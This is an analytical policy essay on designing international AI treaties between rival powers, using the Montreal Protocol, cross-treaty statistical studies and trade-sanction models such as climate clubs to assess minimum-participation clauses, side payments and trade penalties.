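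AI may improve gradually, so that being one step ahead doesn't let a country dominate its rival. It might need to be many steps ahead and have time to turn better software into weapons. Military strength still depends partly on mass-producing equipment such as drones. The country that is behind can also learn from the leader's models or steal them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that AI companies could not stop a determined state from stealing them. If one country seemed close to dominance, others might sabotage or even bomb its data centres.

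A leader might still pull away if AI sped up AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control. Anthropic expects America's advantage in computing power to compound. It said in May that American models were at least several months ahead and that the right policies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But it complained that Chinese companies kept close by copying American models and evading chip controls, which supports the view that leads are hard to keep. It also cautioned that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line.

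These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive, though such a lead matters more the faster AI improves. Governments may also act on the possibility of a decisive advantage without thinking it likely. If theft and copying keep leads short, a treaty's security standards that stopped them would make leads last longer and could increase the reward for racing.

### Matching the device to the rivalry

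In Trust, both states want mutual restraint and mainly need reassurance. A minimum-participation clause requiring both to ratify would ensure that neither was bound alone, and inspections could show each that the other had stopped. Side payments would add little. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence already presents this kind of problem. It reasons that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, racing to build it is too dangerous to be worthwhile, partly because the race could start a war between great powers.

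The leader may also have to reassure its rival about how it would use its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to show that it would not use that advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival cannot observe the leader's intentions and might attack first. A promise to stop training at some level would not reassure the rival if the leader were already far enough ahead to threaten it.

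In Preemption, each state would race even if it knew the other had paused, so reassurance is not enough. The treaty has to change the payoffs by making restraint more rewarding, penalising racing, or exposing cheating so early that it brings no useful lead. In Subversion, only the laggard needs such incentives. If a treaty removed the leader's advantage, the leader might need compensation instead. A payment can work in these cases only if it doesn't shift the balance of power too far.

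Most third states still face a choice closer to the one in the ten-state example, and ordinary payments or trade penalties could be enough to persuade them to join. Their membership would limit leakage but would not remove either main rival's reason to race.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Washington and Beijing are in Preemption or in Trust, because two states that distrust each other will race in both. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails for the sake of American leadership suggests a preference for racing, but it could also reflect a fear that China would not reciprocate. Each government's response to a specific offer of equal restraint with inspections would be better evidence, since a government held back only by distrust would have good reason to accept.

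## How did the Montreal Protocol bring in nearly every state?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The ozone layer screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so thinning it causes more skin cancer and eye disease. The chemicals damage the layer wherever they escape, so every state benefits when any other state limits its emissions, as in the ten-state example.

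The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, and the Ozone Secretariat, its administrative office, reported in November 2026 that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Barrett's model, by contrast, suggests that a treaty like this would either stay small or require very little. The Protocol combined a minimum-participation clause, trade restrictions on non-parties and a fund that pays developing countries' costs. It is the most encouraging precedent for all three devices, but because it used them together, it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

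### The bargain of 1987

The original treaty, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required much less than the present one. Developed countries had to hold their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. For halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, the treaty required only a freeze.

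The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it and together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. If states had not met both conditions by then, it would take effect ninety days after they did. Because of the consumption requirement, no state had to act until most of the big users had also committed, so eleven small countries could not end up bound on their own.

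Sixteen states had ratified the Protocol by mid-December 1988, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan. Seven members of the European Community and the Community itself ratified on 16 December. By the end of the year 29 states had ratified, and the treaty entered into force on the earliest possible date.

Some terms suited particular powers. Members of the European Community could meet their consumption limits jointly. A country could also add the output of new CFC plants to its 1986 baseline if it was already building them and had provided for them in national legislation. This met a demand from the Soviet Union, which had included new plants in its five-year plan. The small concession helped bring two military rivals into the treaty during the Cold War. But refrigerants had no bearing on the military balance, and neither side had to fear that the other would gain a decisive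 lead by cheating.

The Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay every cut in the chemicals it controlled by ten years, as long as the country's annual use stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. Joining therefore placed almost no burden on such a country at first.

The parties can also tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. Under the 1987 rules, they had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. These decisions, called adjustments, bind every party, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

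The parties soon used both procedures. In London in 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The treaty gained most of its depth after the leading states had joined. Harstad's broad, shallow treaty can also become deeper if its members have agreed in advance on a procedure for deepening it. But states will accept such a procedure only if they don't expect it to lead to obligations they can't bear, and the cost of giving up CFCs turned out to be modest.

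### Trade with outsiders

The 1987 text restricted trade with non-parties in stages:

- Within a year of the treaty's start, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties.
- From 1993, developing-country parties could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties. Developed countries could, but each tonne they exported counted as their own consumption, which left them a tonne less to use at home.
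- Within three years, parties had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then stop importing those products from non-parties.
- Within five years, parties had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents.

The 1990 amendment made the export ban binding on all parties. The parties never adopted the last restriction, on products made with CFCs but not containing them, because experts found it impracticable. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs but can't tell whether a factory used them to clean a circuit board.

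Under these rules, a country outside the treaty that had no CFC factory would lose its supply, while one with a factory would lose foreign customers for the chemicals and for goods that contained them. Both losses grew as more states joined.

The parties could exempt a state that had not joined from the trade restrictions if it cut its use as the treaty required and submitted data to show this. The rules therefore penalised states for failing to make the cuts, not simply for staying out.

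The restrictions on trade with non-parties also apply to each amendment separately. Under the amended treaty (*1987 Montreal Protocol*, 2019), a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. A party that declined an amendment could therefore be treated as an outsider again.

### Bringing in China and India

About twenty developing countries had joined by November 1989, including Mexico, the first state to ratify. China and India had not joined. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. They also made their own CFCs and had large home markets, so they had less to lose from the trade rules than a small importing country did.

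China and India could have undone the treaty by staying out. They had about two billion people between them, and few of their households yet owned a refrigerator. As non-parties, they had no ceiling on their use. Even if each had risen only to the treaty's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, together they would have used some 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in 1986.

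At the London meeting in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, and it would rise to $240 million if the two hold-outs, China and India, both joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

Both countries stayed out for more than a year after the first import ban took effect and joined only after the parties had agreed on the Fund. This suggests that the money mattered more to them than the trade rules. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the export ban of 1993 and the restrictions on products were also approaching.

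China became the Fund's largest recipient, and the United States its largest contributor. But in the terms used for AI, China was a third state in 1990. It wasn't competing with the United States for the lead in refrigerants, and the US government had little reason to fear helping Chinese factories modernise.

### How the Fund works

Developed countries pay the contributions and divide them according to the scale used for the United Nations budget. Using an existing scale spared them a separate argument about who should pay how much. Their contributions must be in addition to other aid.

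The Fund covers what the treaty calls "agreed incremental costs", the extra a country spends to comply beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator factory needs a new production line that would cost $1 million, and a CFC-free line costs $1.3 million, the incremental cost is $300,000. The parties keep a list of qualifying costs, such as converting a plant or buying a patent licence, and an executive committee approves the spending. The rules limit what donors pay for. For example, expert estimates of the Fund's needs deduct 15 per cent from payments to manufacturers to allow for foreign ownership.

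Donors and recipients share control of the Fund. Its executive committee has seven members from each group. The parties try to decide the Fund's budget and policies by consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Donors therefore can't impose conditions, or recipients set the budget, without support from the other group. In practice, the parties have not needed formal votes. A dispute over committee seats in July 2026 threatened to cause what would have been the first under the Protocol, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

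The treaty links developing countries' duties to funding, stating that their ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". If the funding is inadequate, a developing country can notify the Secretariat that it is unable to meet its obligations despite its best efforts. The parties must then consider the matter, and they can't start non-compliance proceedings against that country in the meantime. This protects a poor country against donors who promise money to get it to join and then fail to pay.

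Contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007 and have since passed $4 billion. The parties set a new budget every three years.

| Period | Budget agreed | Of which new contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $540 million | $475 million |
| 2024–2026 | $965 million | about half |
| 2027–2029 | $695 million | $360 million |

The parties agreed on the latest budget in Kigali in November 2026. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. They will get 41 to 57 per cent of that, and new contributions are about a quarter below the $475 million agreed for 2021–2023 (IISD, *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*, 2022).

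Donors had prepared for this by disputing the estimate. At the July meeting, Australia and the United States pointed out that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and other donors asked the panel to use actual consumption instead of the maximum the treaty allows. China, Indonesia and others wanted a budget that matched the panel's figures. The large sum left unspent partly supports the donors' argument. Still, the dispute shows a weakness of paying for compliance over several decades, since donors can become less generous once the recipients have joined and converted many of their factories.

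### A second test with the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and their first substitutes, called HCFCs, with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties agreed to cut them too. Most developed countries must reduce their use by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, mainly hot countries, must freeze its use in 2028 and cut it by 85 per cent by 2047.

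By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. The Ozone Secretariat's tenth-anniversary briefing, *Kigali Amendment* (2026), reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries.

The Kigali Amendment helps test whether states will join without facing trade penalties, because its ban on trading HFCs with non-parties doesn't start until 2033. Nearly nine tenths of the Protocol's parties have already joined the amendment. That suggests states will accept fairly deep obligations when they get generous deadlines and some funding, and when their companies can sell the replacements. But governments know the ban is coming, so it may already have influenced some of them. Ratification is also incomplete,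 whereas every earlier amendment has 197 ratifications. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in July that many delegates privately doubted whether the Kigali Amendment would ever become universal.

### What made states join?

Barrett has made the best-known case for the trade rules. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he calls them the main incentive to participate and comply. He observes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because restricting trade would benefit the parties that did it, by keeping CFC production from moving to non-parties.

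Barrett's account implies that each ratification should have made the next one more likely. Ulrich Wagner, an economist, tested this in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016). He treated ratification as a game of timing, in which one state's decision can lead others to join sooner or to wait. Each new party lets outsiders benefit from more cuts without joining, but it also increases the trade they lose by staying out, so the effect depends on which force is stronger. From the dates on which countries ratified, Wagner estimated that ratifications reinforced one another. This agrees with Barrett, but governments may also have followed their neighbours' example, so the dates can't show that trade rules were the cause.

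About twenty developing countries joined before the Fund existed. Because of the ten-year delay, membership cost them little, while staying out put their supply of chemicals at risk. A mild trade threat may therefore have been enough to bring them in. Their joining is weaker evidence that the same threat could have made them accept an immediate, expensive cut.

The rival explanation is that many states would have acted anyway. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s by more than the treaty required, and sooner. Richer countries did more, as one would expect if each country had pursued its own interest. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the Protocol largely recorded reductions that states were already willing to make.

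In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains why they might have been so willing, at least in the American case. He cites estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency, in 1985 dollars. If the United States had made the required cuts alone, it would have gained $1,373 billion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. If other countries had made them too, the American gain would have risen to $3,575 billion at the same cost.

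Unlike a state in the ten-state example, the United States expected to gain about 65 times what it gave up, even if it acted alone. Such a state should make cuts regardless of what others do. The figures also explain why the United States was willing to pay other states to cut. It expected to gain another $2,200 billion from their cuts, while the Fund's entire first budget was at most $240 million. The estimates cover many decades and depend on how one values a life, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

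Industry also had reasons to agree. *A Global Framework for Reducing Greenhouse Gases Arising from Plastics* (Pumberger, Gupta and Camiña, 2024) describes how earlier American restrictions had already pushed companies to develop alternatives. A few companies in the United States, Europe and Japan dominated the market. DuPont and other American producers supported international rules because they didn't want to face restrictions at home that their foreign competitors escaped. Barrett adds that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. He accepts that conditions were unusually favourable, but thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

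Murdoch and Sandler's evidence is strongest for rich countries in the first few years, but even some of those countries' early cuts may have been a response to the treaty. Companies that expected an international agreement had good reason to switch early, and they could invest in substitutes more confidently once they knew their competitors would have to switch too. The study also ends before the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs completely and before China and India joined, so it can't show that self-interest alone would have produced either result.

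Different incentives probably worked on different states. Self-interest explains most of what the United States and other rich producers did, and the treaty assured them that their competitors would do the same. The trade rules and the long delay were probably enough to bring in many smaller countries. China and India needed money to join. If that is right, the Protocol doesn't show that trade restrictions or payments can bring in a leading power that would rather continue the restricted activity, because the leading powers in this case already wanted to stop.

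### Secret production in eastern China

Developing countries had to end their production of CFCs by 2010. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was making it secretly.

A year later, in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how wind carries gases. Emissions from the region had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This growth accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency,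 a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had dropped sharply. The parties did not have to impose trade penalties, because the Chinese government had already accepted the ban and had little to gain from protecting small companies that were breaking its own law. The case is therefore better evidence of how a treaty can help a government control its companies than of how to stop a government that has decided to cheat.

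Scientists could detect the violation without entering China because the gas drifted past monitoring stations abroad. Even so, they discovered the increase about five years after it began. The delay did little harm because the ozone layer takes decades to recover, and a few years of extra emissions set it back only slightly. The same delay could be disastrous under a treaty whose parties have little time to respond to a violation.

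Monitoring stations can also identify the source of emissions only if they are close enough to it. The parties now face a similar problem with HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making other refrigerants. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) puts the gap between the emissions that countries account for and those that scientists infer from atmospheric measurements at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year. Nobody has established the cause. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

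In November 2025, the parties suspended a member's right to trade in a controlled chemical for the first time, stopping all trade in HCFCs with North Korea. This is weak evidence of what they would do to a major power, because they took nearly four decades to use the penalty and used it on a country with little trade to lose.

### Conditions to look for in another field

Several features of the ozone case could be present or absent elsewhere. For the leading powers, whose restraint the treaty needs most, these are worth checking:

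- Each leading power would gain more than it paid even if it acted alone, or at least if its main competitors acted too.
- Its companies can sell a replacement for what the treaty restricts, at a modest extra cost.
- No power could gain a lasting advantage over another by breaking the rules in secret.
- Other states can detect a violation without the suspect's permission, and early enough to do something about it.

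For third states and hold-outs, different conditions matter:

- The members supply or buy enough of the restricted goods that exclusion would hurt, and customs officers can recognise those goods at the border.
- The members benefit from enforcing the trade restriction, so that outsiders believe they will do it.
- Experts can measure what compliance would cost a hold-out, and the cost is small compared with what the donors would gain from its joining.
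- Helping the hold-out to comply does not strengthen it in a way that the donors fear.

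## What do comparisons across many treaties show?

The Montreal Protocol combined several design features, so its success can't show which of them mattered. Researchers have tried to separate the effects by comparing many treaties with and without a given feature. Some of these comparisons measure whether treaties changed what states did, and others measure how many states ratified them.

### Which treaties had an effect

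The broadest comparison, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2022), used methods from medicine to pool earlier statistical studies of what treaties achieved. Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

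Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team could not distinguish the combined results from no effect. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of these treaties may lack rigorous studies. An average can also hide individual successes, such as the Montreal Protocol among environmental treaties.

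The team then compared four kinds of provision in the five weaker fields. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties did better when they had enforcement mechanisms, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body. The researchers had announced in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that they would compare treaties by enforcement, so they didn't pick the result afterwards from many possible comparisons.

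Some of the advantage of trade treaties may come from how the team combined studies of very different outcomes. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its statistical uncertainty. A small effect measured in a huge data set can therefore have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect measured in a small one. Trade economists often have huge data sets, because governments record trade between every pair of countries. The comparison of enforcement mechanisms is also limited, because it leaves out trade and finance and so rests on fewer than 53 treaties.

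Studies that measured change from signing found the largest effects, those that measured it from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured it from entry into force found none, according to Hoffman. This timing is puzzling because nobody can impose a treaty's penalties until it is in force. Perhaps governments that expected penalties changed their policies early, or perhaps the governments that accepted penalties already meant to act.

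### What leads states to ratify

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded which provisions each one contained and how many states had ratified it by 2006 (from 1 to 180). They estimated how the number of ratifications varied with each provision, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

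| Provision | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries only | +648% | Yes |

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments needn't weaken a treaty to attract members. The table only partly supports this, because treaties with numerical targets had lower participation. That effect was small and not significant in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, an earlier version of the work, so it depends somewhat on the method of analysis. The results for monitoring and enforcement are hard to interpret because the researchers recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, not how strong they were. They say they can't fully rule out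 that most of these provisions are largely nominal. If so, the result would be unsurprising, since a state has no reason to stay out of a treaty because of a penalty it never expects to face.

The figure for assistance to developing countries is too large to take literally. It implies that treaties offering assistance had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties. The model predicts 28 ratifications for the international whaling convention, which offers no assistance. Adding assistance would raise the prediction to 209, more than the number of states in the world. The figure is probably so large partly because negotiators offer assistance when they need many poor countries to join, as Bernauer and colleagues recognise. But the effect was stronger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the money did attract them.

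Bernauer and two other researchers later studied treaty funds, using the decisions of 154 countries on 178 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2011. Countries were more likely to join a treaty that had a fund, and more likely still if contributions were voluntary or if the fund paid only a selected group of members. But voluntary contributions make funding less certain for recipients. Ratification data can't show the effects of this, because a shortage of money appears only after states have joined. The Montreal Protocol's fund pays only developing countries but requires rich ones to contribute, and nearly every state joined anyway.

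### How a useless clause can look effective

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that states choose what goes into their treaties. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, warned against inferring from high compliance that treaties work well without enforcement. If governments mostly choose treaties that require little change in their behavior, their compliance is weak evidence of how they would behave under more demanding ones.

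The same problem affects comparisons between provisions. Imagine 50 treaties among willing states, of which 80 per cent succeed, and 50 among reluctant states, of which 20 per cent succeed. Suppose a penalty clause makes no difference to success, but willing states accept it more readily because they don't expect to be penalised. They include it in 40 of their 50 treaties, while reluctant states include it in only 10 of theirs.

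| | Successes among willing states | Successes among reluctant states | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the clause | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Without the clause | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Treaties with the clause succeed more than twice as often as treaties without it, even though the clause has no effect. A researcher who knew which states were willing could compare equally willing states with and without the clause, and would find no difference in success. But willingness is hard to observe, especially before a government has signed anything.

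Comparisons can also make strong provisions look less effective than they are, because governments may save them for hard problems. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, has studied random samples of agreements registered with the United Nations and argues that governments fit the provisions to the problem. In her data, agreements are more likely to provide for settling disputes when members are tempted to cheat or are uncertain about the future. Suppose the clause in the example raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, but reluctant states use it in 40 treaties and willing states in 10. Treaties with the clause would then succeed 42 per cent of the time and those without it 68 per cent.

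So Hoffman and colleagues could have overestimated or underestimated the effect of enforcement. Even if every study they used measured its treaty's effect correctly, treaties with penalties might differ from those without them in other ways that affect success.

Emilie Hafner-Burton argued that human rights clauses in trade agreements are more likely to change behaviour if they are legally enforceable. Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt later showed that selection may have biased that result, as Francois, Hoekman and colleagues (2025) recount in *Deep Trade Agreements, Development Assistance and Sustainability Goals*.

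Francois and colleagues tried to reduce the problem in their own study, which covers more than 120 countries and 279 trade agreements signed between 1958 and 2015. They compared developing countries that had accepted clauses on the environment, labour or civil rights with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not. They found that enforceable clauses had no effect on the corresponding indicators, such as pollution or workers' rights. They also cite a 2024 study by Ryan Abman and others, which suggests that enforceable environmental clauses may partly offset the deforestation that trade agreements bring.

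These results are in tension with the advantage Hoffman and colleagues found for enforcement, but they don't refute it. Francois and colleagues count a clause as enforceable if its wording is precise and the agreement's dispute procedure covers it. A government bound by such a clause might still expect no partner to ever bring a case.

### Why a long list of members can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave the example of a plan to protect the Mediterranean from pollution, which would look like a success if judged only by the number of members. The states around the sea reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and pollution then increased.

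Members of the same treaty can also take on very different duties. Bernauer and colleagues' data list the Kyoto Protocol as a treaty with specific targets and 109 ratifications. Only 37 countries had binding emissions targets under it, so at least 72 of the 109 had none. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified, which lowers the count by only one.

A better measure of depth is how members change their behavior after joining. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* applies this test to the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the GATT, by estimating how much more two countries trade when both are members. It attributes a loss of depth as membership grew to both bodies' practice of deciding by consensus, which gave each new member a veto.

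Data on ratifications also leave out every treaty that governments failed to conclude. Bernauer and colleagues accept that states may keep the hardest problems off the agenda or give up during negotiations. If Washington and Beijing rejected limits on training AI models because inspections were too intrusive, there would be no treaty to count, and a researcher looking only at concluded treaties could infer that monitoring doesn't deter states from joining.

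### From trade treaties to AI treaties

One proposal for an AI treaty already relies on this evidence. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would have to pause developing a model if public AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. In discussing how to attract members, they cite Hoffman and colleagues for the claim that treaties have worked better "when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms". They connect this claim with Trager and colleagues' proposal that certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

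The finding doesn't show that states will limit AI development if someone threatens their trade. Hoffman and colleagues describe trade and finance treaties as one exception and treaties with enforcement as another, and Poirier said that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. More importantly, the finding concerns treaties whose subject is trade. Those treaties may work because each member's exporters gain from them and press their government to stay in.

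A little evidence suggests that trade agreements can change behaviour outside trade. Poirier and Hoffman report that the GATT was linked to lower rates of child labour, but the findings of Francois and colleagues are less encouraging. The result on enforcement is more relevant to the proposal by Trager and colleagues, since losing trade is a kind of penalty. However, that result concerns penalties written into treaties, mostly for members that break the rules, while the proposal would also penalise states that never joined.

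Scholefield and colleagues write that their treaty would need both the United States and China as parties, and that a trade rule adopted by the leading states could be a powerful incentive for others to sign. It is reasonable to hope that this would persuade third states that depend on American or Chinese technology, but it does not explain why the United States and China would adopt the rule.

### Two hundred states and two

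Assistance and funds are associated with wider participation in two overlapping sets of environmental treaties, and the effect of assistance is strongest in the countries that need it most. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is plausible. The result is of some use in deciding how to attract poorer third states, but of little use for rich ones such as the Netherlands and Japan, which have less need of aid.

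The averages are much less informative about the main rivals. The United States and China are only two of the 154 countries in the research on funds, and the results would hardly change even if both behaved differently from the rest. Bernauer and colleagues repeated their analysis for groups of richer and more populous countries, and their main findings held. But these were environmental treaties, in which members rarely had to fear that another member would gain a decisive lead by cheating.

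Counting ratifications also works best when each state decides more or less independently. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* estimates that American ratification of the UN climate convention in 1992 changed how likely Russia was to ratify it, and how likely Mexico and Russia were to join a separate treaty on desertification. If two states are rivals, each might ratify only if the other does.

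Hoffman and colleagues' findings on the size of negotiations look more promising. Treaties tended to have larger effects when fewer countries negotiated them, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than five. He suggests that small groups may do better because their members already think alike, but Washington and Beijing do not. The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, in which two rivals accepted limits on weapons that each feared in the other's hands.

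## When do trade restrictions on outsiders raise participation?

*The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1997) models when trade restrictions could persuade reluctant states to join a treaty. In the model, a credible threat to stop trading with outsiders can bring in every state, in which case the members never have to restrict trade. But the treaty also needs a minimum level of participation, because a few states may not be able to make staying out costly enough.

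### The tipping point

In the ten-state example, a fixed penalty on outsiders has to reach 2.5, the gain from free-riding, to hold all ten in.

Trade penalties usually grow as more states join, since each new member closes another market to outsiders. Suppose each member can impose a loss of 0.5 on every outsider without any loss to itself.

| Other states already in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
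|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Above the tipping point of five members, each remaining state does better by joining, and once all ten are in, none wants to leave.

However, the states may never reach the tipping point. A treaty with four members is still stable, because no outsider wants to be the fifth. A minimum-participation clause set at six would take the states past the tipping point together.

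Restricting trade normally hurts both sides. If the member and the outsider each lose 0.5 from every broken trading relationship, the tipping point rises to seven, because an early joiner must give up trade with everyone still outside. Governments must also agree to link trade to the treaty, and those that expect to stay out have reason to object. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have studied this choice in laboratory experiments where players decide whether to tie their trade with each other to contributions to a common good.

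A threat to cut off trade may not be credible if carrying it out hurts the treaty's members. If one state leaves the ten-member treaty, the other nine lose 0.5 each by cutting off trade with it. Doing so is worthwhile if it brings the state back, since that state's restraint is worth 1 to each of them. If the state stays out anyway, they would do better to resume trading.

*Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) studies a threatened embargo in a model with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much climate change harms them. Depending on how different the groups are, the embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the threat would hold a global treaty together if outsiders believed it, but the members would not want to carry it out. Payments among the members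 can sometimes make the threat credible.

### Climate clubs

Economists have studied trade penalties most closely for climate policy. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries that stay out. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods. According to *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025), all 15 world regions in Nordhaus's model join if the carbon price is at most $25 a tonne and the tariff is above 10 per cent.

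In Bourany's model, the best combination of carbon tax, tariff and membership is a tax of $110 a tonne and a 50 per cent tariff on outsiders, with every country joining except Russia, some other former Soviet states, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. Without free-riding, the best tax would be $130 a tonne.

The countries that stay out are mostly fossil-fuel producers, which lose a lot from a carbon tax. A tariff can't take more from a country than that country gains by trading with the members, so beyond some point a higher tariff makes no difference. Bourany finds that a tariff aimed at oil and gas exports would bring these countries in, because it reduces the income they most want to protect.

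*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) compares two uses of tariffs. In the first, each government taxes imports according to their carbon content but doesn't ask other countries to join an agreement. Even when designed as well as possible, these taxes achieve only 3.4 per cent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would add to countries' own efforts. They don't cover anything that countries produce for their own use. They also give a foreign company little reason to cut its emissions, because the tax is based on the average carbon content for its industry.

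In the other, the tariffs are penalties that a country escapes by joining a club. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour set the club's carbon tax at the highest level that every country would accept. The result depends on who founds the club:

- The European Union alone can achieve 33 per cent of the ideal reduction in emissions.
- The EU and the United States can get every country to accept a tax of $53 a tonne, which cuts global emissions by 18.6 per cent.
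- If China is also a founder, the tax can rise to $89 and the cut to 28 per cent, which is 68 per cent of the ideal.

The most effective club therefore includes both main rivals from the start, so that their combined markets put pressure on everyone else. The model starts with the founders already in place, so it doesn't show why the United States and China would agree to start a club together.

The models also differ on retaliation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allow outsiders to retaliate with tariffs, and everyone still joins. Bourany's main result assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. When they retaliate together in his model, members have more reason to leave a club with a high carbon tax and moderate tariffs, but a large enough club can threaten a trade war so costly that everyone joins. In both models, governments weigh economic gains and losses, but a real government might refuse to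 give in to a threat even when refusing would cost it more.

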